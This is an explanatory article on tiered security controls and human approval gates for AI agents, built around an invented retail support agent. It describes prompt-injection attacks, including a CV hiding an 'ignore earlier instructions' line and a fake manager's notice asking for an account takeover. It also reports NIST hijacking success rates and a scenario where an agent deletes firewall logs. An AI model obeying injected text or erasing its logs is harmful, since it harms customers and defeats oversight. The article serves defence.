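# Tiered security controls for AI systems and the place of human review

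## Background: AI systems, security controls and the NIST framework

Under tiered security control, an organisation matches the strength of an AI system's safeguards to the harm the system could do. Every system gets a common set of safeguards. Systems that could do more damage get additional automatic ones, and a person must approve the most consequential actions in advance. Ordinary information security has long followed the same idea. A payroll database, for example, gets more protection than the canteen menu. Matching safeguards to potential harm became more urgent for AI once companies let AI systems pay out refunds and change customer records, rather than only produce text for a person to read.

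### What there is to secure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an AI system in its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) as any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. This definition covers both spam filters and chatbots. The harder security problems arise with AI agents, a narrower group of systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, such as sending a message or changing a record.

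An agent consists of a model, data, tools and scaffolding, and each needs protection. The model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The data is the material on which a developer trained the model, and the emails, files and records that the model reads while it works. Tools are connections to other software, such as a payment system or a customer database. Scaffolding is the ordinary code that joins the model to its tools and turns its output into real operations. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes agents in similar terms and covers only those that can make lasting changes outside themselves. This restriction is sensible because such an agent can do harm directly, for example by making a wrong payment, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does little harm until somebody relies on it.

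NIST distinguishes the weaknesses an agent shares with any software, such as a flaw in the code that checks passwords, from the risks that come with the model itself. An attacker may feed the model hostile data during training or use, or somebody may have built a hidden backdoor into it. A model that nobody has tampered with may still behave in ways that damage the organisation running it.

Prompt injection is the standard example of hostile data in use. An attacker plants text in material an AI system reads, to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, describes a system that screens job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The system may follow the line as a command instead of reading it as part of the document.

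SQL injection is an older, similar problem. An attacker types database code into a web form, and a carelessly written program runs it. The well-understood fix is to send the program's command and the user's text to the database separately, so the text can never become part of the command. Language models offer no such separation. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that developers of current agents generally have to combine their own trusted instructions with the emails and web pages needed for the task in a single input.

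Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by trying to detect injected text, training models to prioritise genuine instructions, or marking which parts of the input are data. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, all of these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. The centre concluded that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. A filter that stops most attempts is still worth having, so the magazine goes too far in describing these defences as doomed to failure. But a filter cannot be the only control preventing a stranger's email from triggering a payment.

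The NCSC prefers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate powers on his behalf, when he doesn't have those powers himself. The possible harm depends on the model's permissions. A model that reads hostile text but has no tools can at worst write something false or offensive. If the same model has access to a mailbox, the author of the hostile text may be able to use that mailbox without stealing a password or breaking any code.

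In January 2025, NIST staff published tests of attacks on AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and working in simulated workplaces. The strongest previously known attack succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks that the staff developed for that model with the UK AI Security Institute succeeded 81% of the time. On a separate set of five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. The model dates from October 2024, so these percentages don't indicate how current models would perform. The tests still show that a good score against known attacks is weak evidence of security against an attacker who adapts and can try again.

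The five tasks also differed greatly in how much harm they could cause. One was to send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient. Another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. NIST points out that a low success rate for data theft is no reason to disregard it, because the harm would be so much greater. An average over all five tasks does not show this difference in harm, which a security team most needs to know about.

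An organisation that cannot rule out its agent being hijacked can still decide in advance how much a hijacked agent could do. According to SecurityBrief UK, the NCSC advises organisations to concentrate on limiting the impact of a successful injection by controlling which internal systems an AI component can reach and which actions it can trigger. Tiers are a way to make those decisions consistently across many systems.

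### Controls, risk levels and tiers

A control is a technical or organisational measure that makes a harm less likely or smaller, such as a spending limit or a rule that two people must sign for a large payment. One of the oldest controls is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task needs. It mainly limits the blast radius, which is the number of people, records or systems that one wrong action can affect. If an agent can open only the record of the customer it is talking to, it can leak that record but not the rest of the database.

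A risk level is the grade, such as low, medium or high, that an organisation gives a system or an action based on how likely it is to cause harm and how large that harm could be. A tier is a set of controls that the organisation applies to everything at a given risk level. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which causes trouble.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, wrote a framework for its examiners in November 2026. OCC (2026) suggests that controls could grow stronger as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

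The simplest useful arrangement has three tiers of controls, each added to the ones before it. Every AI system gets baseline controls, such as a record of what the system did, whatever its risk level. Systems at higher risk levels also get enhanced controls, such as a daily cap on the value of refunds, which work automatically without a person deciding each case. The third tier adds human review, which requires a person's decision before the action goes ahead.

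Human involvement takes two forms. With human-in-the-loop, an action does not happen until a person approves it. The approval gate is the point in the software where a proposed action waits for that decision. With human-on-the-loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. The OCC makes the same distinction. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the person watching needs both the authority and the "practical ability to intervene". Even then, the person may be too late to stop the first wrong action, which matters a good deal for a bank transfer but very little for a draft that the company can withdraw. The third tier of the model therefore requires human-in-the-loop, while human-on-the-loop can accompany any tier.

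Published models differ in the number and content of their tiers, and some do not sort by risk at all. NIST's request for information groups controls by whether they apply to the model, the surrounding agent system, or people. Its first example in the last group is "approvals for consequential actions". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* adapts the agency's general catalogue of security controls to five uses of AI, and it treats single agents separately from groups of agents working together. The OCC does have risk tiers, but it calls them illustrative and they are not binding on banks.

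The OCC's approach also differs from the three-tier model in how it treats human oversight. The OCC lists the degree of oversight among the possible grounds for classifying a system's risk, whereas in the three-tier model the organisation adds oversight because the risk is high. The three-tier model therefore grades inherent risk, which is the risk before any control is counted, while the OCC's classification can reflect residual risk, which is the risk that remains once controls are in place. If a bank grades an agent as low-risk because a person checks its work, it might then drop the check because of that grade, even though the grade depended on the check. Grading the inherent risk first avoids this circular reasoning.

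### An example: a customer-support agent

The following example and its numbers are invented. An online retailer runs an AI agent that answers customers' questions and handles their complaints. The agent takes 5,000 actions on an ordinary day.

| Action | Number per day | What one wrong action could do |
|---|---:|---|
| Looking up a customer record | 4,000 | Expose one customer's details |
| Sending a reply | 800 | Mislead a customer or disclose private information |
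| Refunding $200 or less | 150 | Lose up to $200 |
| Refunding more than $200 | 30 | Lose a larger sum |
| Changing account permissions | 20 | Hand a customer's account to a stranger |

Suppose someone posing as a customer sends a complaint about a late parcel, followed by a fake notice from the retailer's managers with an instruction to give a new email address control of another customer's account. The scaffolding puts the whole message into the same input as the retailer's real instructions. If the model follows the fake notice, it outputs a properly formed request to change permissions. The account system makes the change because the agent's credentials are valid, and all the conventional software involved has worked as its programmers intended.

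Each tier would affect this attack differently. A baseline record of the agent's actions would let the retailer find out afterwards what happened. An enhanced control might block the change automatically because the account does not belong to the person in the conversation. An approval gate would hold the request until an employee had looked at it, but the employee might not notice anything wrong.

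The retailer could put all 5,000 actions behind an approval gate. At one minute each, reviewing them would take about 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people, and the agent would hardly be worth running. The larger refunds and the permission changes come to only 50 actions, 1% of the total, and one person could review them in less than an hour. Tiers are attractive mostly because they save this much review time. However, they depend on the other 99% of actions being acceptable without a person's decision. There is some reason to doubt this for the 4,000 lookups, because a mistake that exposes one customer in a single lookup could expose thousands if repeated all day.

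### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

An organisation that sets its own tiers still has to satisfy a board, an auditor or a large customer that the tiers cover what they should. A public framework, such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), gives both sides a common list to check against. Congress directed NIST to develop the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published it on 26 January 2023 after several drafts and rounds of public comment, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It is voluntary and written for organisations of any size in any sector. It covers much more than security, including fairness, privacy and whether people can understand a system's outputs.

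The framework divides AI risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets organisation-wide policies, responsibilities and working habits for AI risk. Under Map, it finds out what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it tests for the risks it has identified and tracks them over time. Under Manage, it prioritises the risks, deals with them and responds when something goes wrong. Govern applies at every stage, while the organisation can carry out the other three for one system at a time.

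The framework's four functions are kinds of work rather than levels of protection, and both low-risk and high-risk systems need mapping and measuring. An organisation that wants to relate its tiers to the framework therefore needs a table showing which of its controls correspond to which framework elements. The most specific elements are the subcategories, which are numbered outcomes such as MAP 3.5.

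NIST has kept adding to the framework. In July 2024 it issued a companion profile for generative AI, and in April 2026 its concept note *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* proposed another for operators of critical infrastructure. Related work has turned towards agents. A draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them concentrates on attacks against agents. NIST (2026) released the draft on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December.

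On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), existing statutes, regulations, contracts and documents keep their wording, and the new term incorporates the existing legal definition of AI. The order also calls for a proposed new definition, so the term's scope could change.

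For now, the difference is only in wording. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance issued in October by NIST and two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI agent" in almost the same words that NIST used in January to describe an AI agent. The new term can still mislead, because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, which the retailer's support agent is not. Federal agencies also use the terms inconsistently, and some were still writing "AI" in early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

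The framework is also due to change. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. During 2026, NIST's website carried a notice that version 1.0 was under revision. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The diagram accompanying the announcement shows the same four functions. If the draft is adopted, a mapping to those functions will probably need little more than a new title, but a mapping that relies on individual subcategories will need a line-by-line check against the final text.

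## Baseline controls and the automatic controls added above them

Baseline controls are compulsory for every AI system in an organisation, so a project team may not drop one just because its own system looks harmless. The organisation may allow exceptions, but a named person with the authority to accept the risk should grant them in writing.

*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, describes baseline controls as "what every system must have". It then adds safeguards for the design, development, deployment and operation of a system. These additions depend on the stage a system has reached, not on how much harm it could do.

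### How a baseline differs from a legal duty and from good practice

A legal duty binds an organisation whether or not the organisation agrees to it, and often specifies a result but not a method. A privacy law might require the retailer to keep customers' details safe but not mention AI agents or their passwords. The retailer chooses its own baseline, partly to meet such duties. It could satisfy every item in that baseline and still break the law, for instance by keeping customer data for too long.

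NIST tells organisations that they may borrow "as many – or as few" of its AI security suggestions as suit them. A list of good practices like this becomes a baseline only when an organisation refuses to launch any system that lacks the items on it.

The ten key practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 are voluntary in the same way. The three agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they say the practices may also suit companies deploying such agents. Their concern is an agent that takes significant actions without an instruction from its operator or an attacker. They count an action that follows a prompt injection as instructed, so the fake notice in the retailer's inbox is a different problem. The technical controls they recommend are useful against both problems because a limit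 on payments, for example, works the same way whoever caused the payment.

### The federal catalogue and its three baselines

NIST publishes the US government's standard catalogue of security controls as SP 800-53. Each control has a code, such as AC-6 for least privilege. The catalogue has far too many controls to apply to any single system, so a companion publication, SP 800-53B, defines three starting sets, called the low, moderate and high baselines.

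A federal agency chooses its baseline controls by grading its system under the FIPS 199 standard. It assesses how much harm would follow if information leaked, if somebody altered it, or if the system stopped working. Limited harm means low impact, serious harm means moderate impact, and severe or catastrophic harm means high impact. The system's grade is the highest of the three ratings. Agencies must start from the matching baseline and then adjust it to their circumstances, whereas private companies can generally choose whether to use it.

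"Baseline" therefore has two meanings. The federal baselines are themselves a kind of tier, since a system gets one of the three according to its impact. The three-tier model for AI has a single baseline that applies to everything. The federal low baseline is a poor starting point for an AI agent because it omits AC-6 (least privilege), which first appears at the moderate level, and an agent's permissions largely determine how much damage a hijacker can do.

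NIST's term "control enhancement" causes similar confusion. It refers to an extra requirement attached to one control, which can appear in any of the three baselines. Enhanced controls in the three-tier model, by contrast, are a layer of automatic measures for higher-risk systems.

### NIST's overlays for AI systems

An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or setting. Its writers select controls, reword them where necessary, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often a check should run. NIST offers its AI overlays as a starting point and does not require organisations to use them.

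The project covers five uses of AI, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes separately:

- generative AI, such as an assistant that writes text
- predictive AI, such as a system that reviews CVs or assesses credit applications
- a single AI agent
- several agents working together
- the development of AI models, where the overlay would connect the catalogue to NIST's existing advice for developers

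So far, the predictive overlay is the only one with much published detail. In an annotated outline from January 2026, NIST (2026) works through two cases, a system that predicts when machinery will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants. For each control, the outline has space to record whether the moderate baseline already includes it, at which stage of the system's life it applies, how to adapt it and which known attack it addresses. Under the adapted text for AC-6, for example, an organisation should work out the minimum access rights for users, services, models and data pipelines. Including models is useful because traditional access reviews concentrate on people and their accounts.

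NIST assumes in the outline that the organisation has graded its AI system as moderate impact and already has the moderate baseline in place. This keeps the overlay short but means it can't be used on its own. The outline's examples include a measure to prevent data from leaving the network, SC-7(10), but not the basic network boundary control, SC-7, to which that measure belongs. A small company that installed only the listed items would have gaps that the list doesn't reveal. NIST asked for comments on the assumption about the baseline and said it would revisit it.

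The work has gone more slowly than planned. NIST first aimed to release a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target for the first two volumes to the quarter ending in June 2026 and put the volume on agents last. It planned to finish all final versions in 2027. On 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed the project to match the executive order on "super intelligence", the project page still listed nothing newer than the January outline. The retailer therefore has no NIST overlay for its support agent and must build a baseline from other guidance.

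### A baseline for the support agent

The retailer's first step is to give the agent its own identity, with an account and credentials that no employee or other agent uses. If the agent logs in as the customer-service manager, it gets all of the manager's powers, and when it changes a customer's email address, the records will show that the manager did it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations never change, share among agents or protect badly. A separate identity makes the agent's actions traceable and lets the retailer cut off the agent without locking out anyone else. It does not protect against the fake notice, because the agent makes the resulting request under its own valid identity.

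Least privilege gives more protection, because the retailer can issue a temporary permission at the start of each conversation that opens only the signed-in customer's record. This doesn't automatically restrict the tool for changing account permissions, which may accept any account number, so the retailer has to limit that tool as well. It should also consider whether the agent needs the tool at all, since staff could handle the 20 permission changes a day themselves and an attacker can't misuse a tool that the agent doesn't have.

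It also matters when permissions are checked. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an imaginary support agent, much like the retailer's, that sorts customer tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent continues to rely on permission decisions it stored earlier. The attacker can then use sensitive account functions and move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check on every request would have blocked access to the account functions, and better separation between the agents would have protected the refunds.

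A network allowlist limits an agent to a set of approved addresses. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist where possible and a monitored gateway for the remaining connections. The support agent might need only the order database, the courier's tracking service and the mail server. If the allowlist contains only those, the agent can't send customer records to an attacker's website, but it could still email them. The retailer should therefore also restrict the 800 daily replies to the email address on each customer's file.

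Isolation keeps a problem in one place from spreading. The agencies suggest single-use infrastructure, which for the retailer would mean creating a fresh working environment for each conversation and deleting it afterwards. Hostile text in Monday's complaint then can't stay in the agent's memory and influence what it does for another customer on Tuesday.

Input and output checks examine what goes into the model and what comes out. Some estimate whether there is a problem, such as a filter that looks for hidden instructions in a complaint. Others apply fixed rules in ordinary code, such as a rule that a refund can't exceed the price the customer paid. The retailer should use both but rely mainly on the fixed rules, because an attacker can reword a message until the filter misses it, but rewording doesn't change the refund limit.

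Logging records which identity did what, when, and in response to which input. It lets the retailer find the other customers affected by a wrong refund, though it won't prevent the first one. The agent must not be able to edit its own log. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes backup storage that nobody can alter, particularly for logs.

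Finally, the retailer needs a way to stop the agent quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA call for mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. These should work from outside the model, for example by cancelling the agent's credentials, because a message asking the agent to stop relies on the component that may have gone wrong. The retailer could also cancel only the refund permission and leave the agent answering questions, which makes staff less reluctant to act on a suspicion.

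A company that rents its model can't supply the whole baseline itself. RAND's list for the design phase includes guards and biometric locks for computer rooms, 90 days of stored access records and secure destruction of old hardware. The retailer has no such rooms, so it has to rely on what the model's provider guarantees by contract for these controls.

### Enhanced controls

Enhanced controls, the automatic layer above the baseline, are most useful against repeated actions. A single $200 refund does modest harm, but software can issue thousands of them before anyone arrives at work.

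A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. If an attacker gets the agent to issue 1,000 refunds of $200, the retailer loses $200,000, although every payment was within the rules. On an ordinary day the agent makes 150 small refunds, which total at most $30,000. A daily cap of $30,000 would therefore never block these refunds, and it would prevent most of the $200,000 loss. If most refunds are well below $200, the retailer can set the cap lower.

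Rate limits do the same for lookups. The agent makes 4,000 a day, or about 170 an hour if they are spread evenly. If the retailer has a million customers and limits the agent to 300 lookups an hour, copying the whole customer database would take more than four months. But the attacker could still get up to 7,200 records a day, so the limit mainly slows the theft, which helps only if something raises an alarm.

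Anomaly detection software learns the agent's ordinary pattern of activity and reacts when the agent departs from it. If the agent normally changes 20 account permissions a day and has changed 60 by noon, the software can suspend that tool immediately. An alert that waits in an inbox until Monday is much weaker and hardly counts as an automatic control. The method can miss small attacks. If a fake notice asks the agent for one permission change among its usual 20, the activity looks normal. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly notes that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss attackers working under a trusted agent's identity until a clear anomaly appears.

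At higher risk levels the retailer can also separate the part of the agent that reads strangers' messages from the part that can spend money. A model without tools reads the complaint and fills in a short form with an order number and a reason for the refund. The payment side receives only the form, so the fake notice never reaches it. A customer can still lie about a parcel that did arrive, but a lie about one parcel is a much smaller problem than control over the refund system.

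In independent testing, people who did not build the system try to break it, both before launch and at intervals afterwards. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to test their control measures with both human testers and AI systems before relying on those measures, but to use AI testers only where they could not harm critical systems by acting outside the agreed limits. The OCC suggests that uses with higher consequences may warrant more independent validation.

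### Controls by level in Singapore's framework

The *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, is one of the more detailed published lists of controls for agents. It separates baseline risks, which all agents share, from risks that come with a particular capability, such as making payments or running code. Singapore's national framework refers readers to it for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

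*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out the full method and gives each control one of three levels. The examples below are from the paper, chosen to suit an agent that makes refunds.

| Level | Status | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "Cardinal" | Organisations must adopt it | Log all of the model's inputs and outputs |
| 1, "Standard" | Organisations should adopt it or adapt it meaningfully | Give each agent a unique identity; let the agent propose transactions while a separate program executes them |
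| 2, "Best Practice" | Recommended for high-risk systems | Run fraud detection on the transactions the agent proposes |

These levels resemble tiers, but they rank controls by how essential they are, whereas tiers determine which systems get which controls. Only Level 2 refers to high-risk systems. The levels also don't separate automatic controls from human review, since some kinds of human approval appear at Level 0 and others at Level 1. An organisation can't simply rename Level 0 "baseline" and Level 1 "enhanced", because the baseline would then omit a unique identity for each agent, which few agents should go without.

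An organisation using the framework lists an agent's capabilities, looks up the risks attached to them, scores each risk for impact and likelihood, and applies controls to the risks that score above a threshold it chooses. In one example, Khoo and colleagues start with 38 possible risks for an imaginary research agent, keep ten and arrive at 17 controls. Scoring saves a lot of work, but it also allows an organisation to drop a control that is supposed to be compulsory. Khoo and colleagues rate the likelihood of the research agent using a compromised model at one out of five, because it already uses models from trusted providers. The risk therefore falls below the threshold, and the Level 0 control that requires trusted providers is dropped. A baseline avoids this problem because it applies before the organisation scores any risks.

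The framework also has not yet been evaluated empirically, as Khoo and colleagues acknowledge in their own comparison of frameworks. RAND ranks the controls for each phase by how much risk they could reduce, but it calculated the ranking from a weighted list of threats and presents it only as a starting point. Both the framework and the ranking are informed judgements about what should help.

### Whether a baseline holds when the model is deceived

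Security engineers often want baseline controls to work even when an attacker has deceived the model and no person is watching. This standard has a strong case because nobody can rule out prompt injection and the retailer can't afford to have people check all 5,000 daily actions, so both conditions will eventually occur together. Some of the retailer's baseline controls meet the standard much better than others.

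| Control | When the model follows an attacker | When nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions to the model | Fails | Fails unnoticed |
| Filter for hidden instructions | Has already missed the attack | Fails unnoticed |
| Separate identity | Still ties each action to the agent | Works |
| Least privilege | Holds | Holds |
| Network allowlist | Holds, except through permitted channels | Holds |
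| Fresh environment for each conversation | Confines hostile text to one conversation | Holds |
| Fixed rules on outputs | Hold for whatever the rules cover | Hold |
| Logging | Continues, if the agent can't alter the log | Stops nothing until somebody reads it |
| Stop mechanism | Works, if it is outside the model | Needs an automatic trigger |

The controls that work against an attacker are those that ordinary software enforces outside the model. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend clear instructions about the limits of a task, among other measures. Such instructions may well prevent honest mistakes, but the retailer should not rely on them to stop an attacker.

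Even the controls that hold depend on correct settings. An allowlist can fall out of date, or a developer can widen a permission for a test and forget to narrow it again. The three agencies tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit such errors frequently. Even with correct settings, permission checks can't establish whether a permitted action is justified. If a customer falsely claims that a $150 parcel never arrived, the agent may refund the right person from the right account, below every limit, and no control in the table will block the payment.

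The standard is therefore reasonable if it means that the baseline should keep a deceived model within boundaries the organisation has chosen in advance, but too strong if it means that the baseline should prevent every wrong action. The retailer can test whether the boundaries hold by having a tester write the model's output by hand, request the most damaging actions imaginable and see which ones the rest of the system carries out. The result doesn't depend on how well the current model resists manipulation, so it remains useful when the retailer changes models.

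### The cost in usefulness

All of these restrictions make the agent less useful. An agent that can open only one customer's record can't resolve a problem with a gift that one customer bought and another received. If every conversation starts in a fresh environment, the agent may have no record of what it promised the same customer yesterday. A daily refund cap will block refunds to honest customers on the day a warehouse floods, when the retailer most needs the agent's help. If the agent sends 800 replies a day and a filter wrongly stops one in 100, about eight customers a day will have to wait for an employee.

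Public authorities disagree about how much efficiency to give up for security. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should consider simplifying or abolishing a repetitive process before automating it. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, quotes their advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. Taken literally, their advice would bar the support agent from changing account permissions. The OCC expects banks to use agents in payments and credit decisions, and suggests stronger controls as the consequences grow.

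The OCC's approach seems more practical for a retailer, because many useful tasks carry some risk and a flat ban treats a $20 refund much like a change of account ownership. But it works only if the stronger controls are in place, and neither authority measures how much work those controls prevent. The retailer can measure this by counting the legitimate requests each control blocks. Separate identities and protected logs will block almost none, so there is little reason to leave them out of any system. Tight access limits and spending caps will block more, and the retailer can pass the blocked requests to staff or loosen a limit that causes too much trouble. It should do so openly and record the reason, because employees tend to work around controls they find unbearable, which leaves the retailer with less protection than its records show.

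## Human review as a security control

When an automatic limit blocks a refund and the retailer passes the request to an employee, the employee's judgement becomes part of the retailer's security. She may catch a lie that fixed rules miss, provided she can investigate the case and has the final say on whether to pay the refund.

Human review is a security control in which a person examines an AI system's actions and can change their consequences. How much the reviewer can change depends mostly on when the review happens.

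### Before, during or after the action

With human-in-the-loop review, an employee can prevent a bad $900 refund. With human-on-the-loop review, a supervisor can suspend the refund tool when something looks odd, but usually only after one or two bad payments. An auditor who reads the log a week later can try to recover the money and correct the rule that allowed the refund.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, concentrates on review of running systems in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), because a person can then still step in before an output takes effect. It accepts that organisations with a very high volume of decisions may have to review a sample instead, but warns that harm may already have happened by the time of the review. Its later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives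 10% of logged decisions as an example of a sampling rate. If the retailer checked 10% of its 150 small refunds each day, it would have a one in ten chance of checking any particular bad refund. Auditing a sample is better at finding errors that recur. If an agent misreads one courier's delivery codes every day, even a modest sample will soon include the mistake.

An emergency stop also gives a person power over an AI system, but using it doesn't require judging any single action. The EDPS checklist includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators halt a whole system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a systemic fault. Stopping should be quick, whereas approving a payment should take as long as the evidence requires. Confusing the two can make an organisation less safe. Microsoft's cloud security benchmark, a list of recommended controls for users of its cloud services, gives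 the example of a factory where a supervisor must approve certain requests to a voice assistant, including a request to shut down a production line. This is a sensible protection against false commands only if workers also have an emergency stop button that doesn't need the supervisor's approval.

Under two-person authorisation, an action needs the agreement of two people. The EDPS calls this the four-eyes principle and describes two versions. In one, the second person checks the first person's decision. In the other, both decide without seeing each other's answer. The EU's AI Act has a rule of this kind for systems that identify people. According to a presentation on the Council of Europe's website, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it, though national or EU law can make exceptions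 for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An open-source Microsoft toolkit for agents has a similar option to require a quorum for approval. A second person protects well against a careless or bribed colleague, but adds much less protection when both read the same misleading screen.

People decide whether to deploy an AI system before they know which actions it will propose. Under control AI-1 in Microsoft's benchmark, for example, a security team reviews a model and a business owner signs off on it before it goes into production. De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, separate this decision from the review of individual actions. In their design, AI drafts searches of a company's security logs. A review board decides whether the system is ready for production, and a person still has to approve each sensitive search. The board's approval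 can't replace that person's because the board hasn't seen the search.

### The five user roles

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role each leaves to its user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces autonomy scales like this one back to the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea work.

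| Level | User's role | Division of work | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads, and the agent helps on request | The agent does nothing until the user calls on it or approves its suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | The user can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for knowledge and preferences | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
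| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | The user supplies what is missing, or approves or refuses the action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

These names describe the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the scale with an older one in which the "consultant" is a fairly passive AI that works only when a person calls on it. A supplier who advertises a "consultant-level" agent could therefore mean a tool that waits for questions or one that runs for hours by itself.

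Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every step. The retailer can also give the same agent different amounts of freedom for different actions. For example, its employees might act as observers for record lookups and approvers for large refunds.

For this scale, Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. The user of the retailer's support agent is therefore the customer, who shouldn't approve her own refund. The retailer has to assign the approver's role to an employee who gains nothing from the payment.

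The approver role that Feng and colleagues describe also has a weakness, because it relies on the agent to identify when approval is needed. They acknowledge that the agent may have difficulty determining which actions are consequential. An approval gate avoids this difficulty by using ordinary software to decide when to request approval.

### An approval gate on a $900 refund

Suppose a customer writes that a $900 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent looks up the order and proposes refunding $900 to the card that paid for it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) makes it a general principle that the model proposes actions and software outside the model authorises and executes them. If the agent held the payment system's credentials, it could bypass this authorisation, either by mistake or because an attacker had told it to.

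The software outside the model marks the proposal as authorised, needing approval or denied. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying prohibitions first and automatic permissions next, and sending whatever remains to a person. At the retailer, the software denies any refund larger than the price the customer paid, then authorises any other refund of $200 or less. The $900 refund falls under neither rule, so it needs approval. If permissions came first, the software would authorise a $150 refund on a $40 order before checking it against the price paid. If the software could not deny requests by itself, employees would have to review requests that nobody should approve, and they would eventually approve one.

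The software then halts the run and saves it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a saved snapshot that contains the tool, the exact parameters, the records they refer to and a risk assessment. The halt must come before the run has any effect on the outside world. If the agent has already emailed the customer that a refund is coming, an employee who refuses it has to break a promise. Saving the request is equally important because the agent would otherwise have to produce it again after the approval, and a language model may give a different amount or order number the second time. Meanwhile, the agent can do other work, so one slow approval doesn't delay every customer.

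The reviewer should see the request exactly as the payment system will receive it, including the amount, the order and the card. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also showing the agent's reasons, what will change and how to undo it. The reasons are helpful, but they come from the agent, which the customer's message may have manipulated. So the reviewer also needs evidence from other sources, such as the price in the order database, the courier's delivery record and earlier refunds on the account.

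Many products give reviewers little information about the action awaiting approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was working. Most of the prompts showed a raw command on a single line, and some only asked whether to allow the action. An employee who sees only "Refund $900?" has to decide based on her trust in the agent.

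If she approves, her approval must cover this refund and no other. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes an approval that is short-lived, applies to one exact action and works once. Just before release, the software checks that the request still matches, that the approval is still valid and that nobody has used it yet. Each check prevents a different failure:

- If the software doesn't compare the requests, somebody could change the receiving card after the approval.
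- If the approval works more than once, an automatic retry after a network fault could pay the customer $1,800.
- If it never expires, a refund that a breakdown has delayed for three days could go to a customer who has since accepted a replacement machine.

The tests in *ZeroGate* covered repeated requests and recovery from faults under controlled conditions. They don't show how many real attacks the design would stop.

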